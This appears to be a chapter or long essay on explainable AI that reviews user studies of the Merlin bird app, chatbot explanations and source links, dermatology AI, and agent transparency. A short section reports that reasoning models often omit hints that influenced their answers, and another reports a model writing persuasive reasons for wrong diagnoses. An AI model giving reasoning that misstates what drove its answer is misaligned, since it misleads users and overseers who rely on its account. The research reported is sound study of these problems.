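Examiners could also use individual explanations as evidence, provided the bank had kept the model and data behind each decision. In the example above, an examiner could reduce the applicant's card balance to €600, rerun the saved model and confirm that her score rises to 600, a test no applicant could run herself. Repeating this for a few hundred refusals would take a programmer perhaps a day and would show whether the bank's counterfactuals were true.

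## Users of a bird identification app and of chatbots

Merlin is a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Birdwatchers choose to use it and lose little when it is wrong, whereas a person refused credit has no say over the software that assessed her. For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 Merlin users about what they wanted to know.

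### What birdwatchers wanted to know

All but one of the 20 used Merlin at least once a week. The group ranged from beginners to ornithologists, and from people who didn't know that the app used AI to people who built AI systems for a living. Each interview lasted about an hour and included a survey based on the XAI Question Bank.

The researchers then showed each person three real results from Merlin: a correct one, a mistake that an experienced birdwatcher might make, and a mistake that no person would make. Because the researchers had no access to Merlin's model, they mocked up four kinds of explanation for these results.

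| Mock-up | What it showed | What users liked | What users disliked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Red patches over the parts of the photo that counted as evidence | Quick to take in | Often just highlighted the whole bird |
| Examples | Similar photos from the training data | Easy to compare with their own photo | Didn't show which features mattered |
| Concepts | A list of features such as "long beak", each with a number | Resembled the way birdwatchers teach each other | Vague features and confusing numbers |
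| Prototypes | Boxes around parts of the bird, each matched to a similar part in a training photo | The same, and more visual | Cluttered, and some parts, such as feet, were uninformative |

Fourteen people named prototypes as a favourite. In the survey, most or all of them said they were curious about every question they couldn't already answer. But when the interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out, half gave answers like "I wouldn't go tremendously out of my way", and one preferred to keep the mystique.

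Their requests became much more specific when they discussed using the app. Eight wanted to see how confident Merlin was, so they would know when to doubt it. Another suggested that it should name only the family, such as wrens, when the species was uncertain. One wanted it to mark the seconds of a recording in which it detected each bird, because it's hard to check a result when several birds are singing at once.

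They also wanted to give the app better input. One had worked out that Merlin did best with a well-lit side view, and raised the contrast of dull photos before uploading them. Others had tested the app by playing it sounds not made by birds or by removing the location.

Explaining the model's internals wouldn't necessarily help people take better photos. A heat map on a failed photo shows where the model found its evidence, but not that a side view would have worked. Merlin's developers could work out that advice by comparing its accuracy on side views and other photos. Kim and colleagues cite VizWiz, an app that helps blind people get answers about their surroundings and prompts them to adjust the lighting, framing and distance of their photos. Prototypes were the most popular mock-up, but only one person said prototypes would help with taking better photos.

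People most often wanted explanations to help them learn. Fourteen hoped that explanations would teach them to identify birds without the app, while seven would use them to decide when to trust it. Learners need facts about birds, so an accurate explanation would not help them if the model had relied on the branch in the background. One user also worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would teach beginners something false.

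The study shows what people hoped to do with explanations. Its mock-ups did not describe how Merlin really works, and nobody measured whether seeing them helped anyone achieve those goals, such as taking a better photo or spotting a mistake.

### Chatbot answers with reasons and links

A chatbot based on a large language model usually follows its answer with a few sentences justifying it, even when the user hasn't asked for an explanation. These sentences give reasons to think the answer is correct, but they don't necessarily describe how the model arrived at it.

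In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested how a chatbot's explanations and source links affect readers. The team included two of the Merlin researchers. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Each question was hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered it correctly. For every question, participants saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. The answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants could click on the links but not search the web.

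| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the results for right and wrong answers. People followed bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions whose true answers seem unlikely.

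Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. The rise for wrong answers was 4.6 points, which on its own could be chance because the margin of error is about six. Links came closer to producing appropriate reliance, because people followed more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

If people behaved the same way with a more accurate chatbot, explanations would lead to more correct answers than links once the chatbot was right more than about 75% of the time. At 90% accuracy, people would be right 72% of the time with explanations and 69% with links. But they would still accept about five in six of the chatbot's wrong answers.

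Explanations also made people less likely to question a wrong answer. When the answer came without an explanation or links, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about it, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation.

Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People followed 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident in three of the 12 questions, so those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. If the effect is real, people will find it harder to spot the errors of a chatbot that writes more coherently without becoming more accurate.

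Links help most when people open them, but 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. More careful people probably click more, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Even those who clicked were usually wrong in these cases, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

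Making the evidence for a chatbot's claims easier to see may not reduce how much people rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim in a chatbot's answer about research papers to the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the chatbot less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but relied on it about as much.

### Arguments on both sides

Another idea is to have the model give reasons against its answer as well as for it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems from a very difficult engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Four of the eight answers were right, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

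There were five groups of 25 people. The percentages for wrong answers below follow from the accuracy figures in the paper.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
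| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The results fit that conclusion, but the evidence is thin. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of less than 14 points could easily be chance. People who saw the full reasoning were just as accurate overall as those who saw both sides.

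The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was highest (47%) in the group that saw only the answer, although the paper's introduction says that reasoning and one-sided arguments increase it compared with no explanation.

### Moles, melanoma and confident text

The stakes are higher when someone asks AI about a mole. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 lay people each looked at 12 photos and decided whether the mole was harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department.

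Everyone saw a model's prediction and its confidence. The model was right about 10 of the 12 photos. One group saw only the prediction and confidence, while the others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. GPT-4V wrote reasons for whatever the first model had predicted, so when that model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole didn't match.

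| What came with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

People were right about 70% of the time on their own. Written explanations made people follow the AI more, so they helped the most when it was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The extra harm compared with showing the prediction alone was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035).

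On average, people with written explanations still improved the most, although the overall differences between the groups could be due to chance. If people responded the same way to a weaker model, its accuracy would have to fall below about 58% before the written explanations did worse than the prediction alone. But an average doesn't show individual mistakes, which matter most here because someone who wrongly believes that a mole is harmless may not see a doctor until the cancer has spread.

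When the AI was wrong, the written explanations also made people's confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right. Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that people who had the written explanations were more confident in their wrong answers. The explanations were persuasive even when dermatologists had rated them as poor.

The researchers also tested 153 primary care doctors, who seemed much harder to mislead. Wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation came with the prediction. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, since doctors can check an explanation against what they already know, while lay people may have only the explanation to rely on.

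That is plausible, but the doctors had a much harder task. They had to name the disease in each photo from dozens of possibilities, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have scored the same. Wrong predictions did mislead the clinicians in the Michigan experiment, who had started with much higher accuracy.

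For a fairer comparison, the researchers gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" people among them. They counted people as deferential if they got no cases right when the AI was wrong. That would include a student who ignored the AI but didn't know the disease, so the difference may partly reflect knowledge rather than resistance to the AI.

Written explanations were also the kind that helped doctors least. They raised accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, but that difference could be due to chance too.

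Half the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's first. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, but among doctors who received written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. Asking for users' own views first seems an easy precaution, at least when they have one.

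### Whether stated reasoning is the real reasoning

GPT-4V wrote its text after a different model had made the diagnosis. Many chatbots now produce reasoning before they answer, which looks more like a record of how they got there. Researchers test whether it is one by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, so a complete record should mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so the test may overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when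 the model needs it to get the answer, but that models can keep writing long after they have settled on one. A reader can check each step of a calculation, but a list of reasons for recommending a hotel may leave out something that influenced the choice.

### Before, during and after an agent's task

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent also takes actions, such as booking a hotel. Suppose a user asks a team of agents to arrange a trip on 03/04, meaning 4 March. The first agent reads the date as 3 April, the second finds a room for that night and the third pays for it. The later agents both did their jobs correctly, so an explanation of the payment alone wouldn't reveal the mistake.

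For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built systems of this kind and used them in their own work. The employees' requests concerned different moments in a task, and Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) point out in *Not All Explanations Are Sought* that each moment has a drawback.

| Moment | What the builders asked for | On the trip | Drawback |
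|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A clear statement of what the system can and can't do | "These agents can book non-refundable rooms but can't cancel them" | Too much to read before starting |
| During | A view of what each agent is doing and what information it has | "Searching for hotels for 3 April" | Interrupts the user |
| After | A log of each step, including the data and tools each agent used | The first agent converted 03/04 to 3 April | Comes too late to save the money |

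The builders disagreed about who should see all this. One thought it was too early to show the workings to ordinary users, and that developers needed them first to find faults. Others wanted users to see the agents' messages as a group chat or a flow diagram. The "catch-22" in the title came from an interviewee who thought that businesses need transparency to trust these systems in the long run, but won't ask for it until they are convinced that the systems work. That is a reason to build the log early, because a log added after the first failure can't explain it.

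Studies of users raise similar points to those made by builders, who know these systems far better than most users do. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) drew on interviews with eight design practitioners and sessions in which 20 users worked with a mock agent played by a researcher. Its design considerations include previews of the task, explanations of the agent's activity, ways to take control and a clear sign that the task is over. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), some users enjoyed watching a continuous stream of text from the agent and others disliked it. Users also valued being able to interrupt the agent, and some didn't know what to do next when it had finished.

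Researchers can learn from interviews what people ask for, but not whether a preview would prevent a wrong booking. A user who has to approve 30 steps may stop reading after the first few and miss a wrong date in a later one.

### Whether people look for explanations at all

Beretta and Rinzivillo argue that researchers have worked hard on making explanations available without asking when people want them. They borrow a theory from Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein, in which people decide whether to seek information by considering whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding.

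Someone who has just received an AI's verdict on a mole might skip the explanation because she has decided to see a doctor anyway, is afraid of what she will read, or believes she already knows how the app works. People also misjudge how useful information will be. She may see no point in checking the app if it has been right before. Others make the opposite mistake and keep asking for reasons when nothing can change the outcome, which wastes time and can create a false sense of control.

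Beretta and Rinzivillo's paper is a position paper with no new data. The Merlin interviews and the unopened links fit their argument, but neither study tested the three motives.

Skipping an explanation can also be sensible. In Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment, people who opened a link took 2.1 minutes per question and were right 60% of the time, compared with 1.1 minutes and 49% for those who didn't. Checking a possible melanoma is worth an extra minute, but identifying a bird may not be. However, users have to decide whether to check before they know whether the answer is wrong, and a fluent explanation makes them more confident that it is right.

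### Explanation as a conversation

In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) propose that designers treat an explanation as an exchange, in which timing, tone and earlier messages matter, rather than as a finished object. Their example is Margaret, a fictional 72-year-old whose health app suggests that she talk to her doctor. She asks the app what she said to worry it. It replies with her blood pressure averages, the number of days she had fatigue and a 61% "adherence score" for her medication. Confused, she puts the phone down and never raises the matter with her doctor.

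A better app might start with one point, such as Margaret's missed tablets, and ask whether she wants to hear more. That seems sensible and would suit the way people normally explain things to each other. But Mathur and Desai present their scenarios as provocations for designers and researchers, and have not tested whether such a conversation would get more people like her to speak to their doctors.

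*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) compared a conversational assistant with a dashboard of explanations. People who used the assistant understood the AI system better and trusted it more. Both groups relied on the system too much, and this was worse when a large language model powered the conversation. The researchers suspect that both formats made people feel they understood the system better than they did.

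Asking a chatbot more questions may not expose its mistakes either. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them try again using follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling it that it was wrong. Only three of the 47 answers changed, all from wrong to right, and in two of the three, ChatGPT gave the right answer the second time. Participants became more confident in 19 answers and less confident in eight. The group was small, and the 2024 version of ChatGPT they used is now old.

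Another of Mathur and Desai's fictional users, David, asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that he had mentioned travelling with a child and liking the outdoors, so it chose somewhere with family-friendly parks. David is satisfied, but he can't tell whether those remarks affected the recommendation or whether the model came up with the reason afterwards. As he keeps talking to it, it has more of his remarks to draw on to make any recommendation sound personal.
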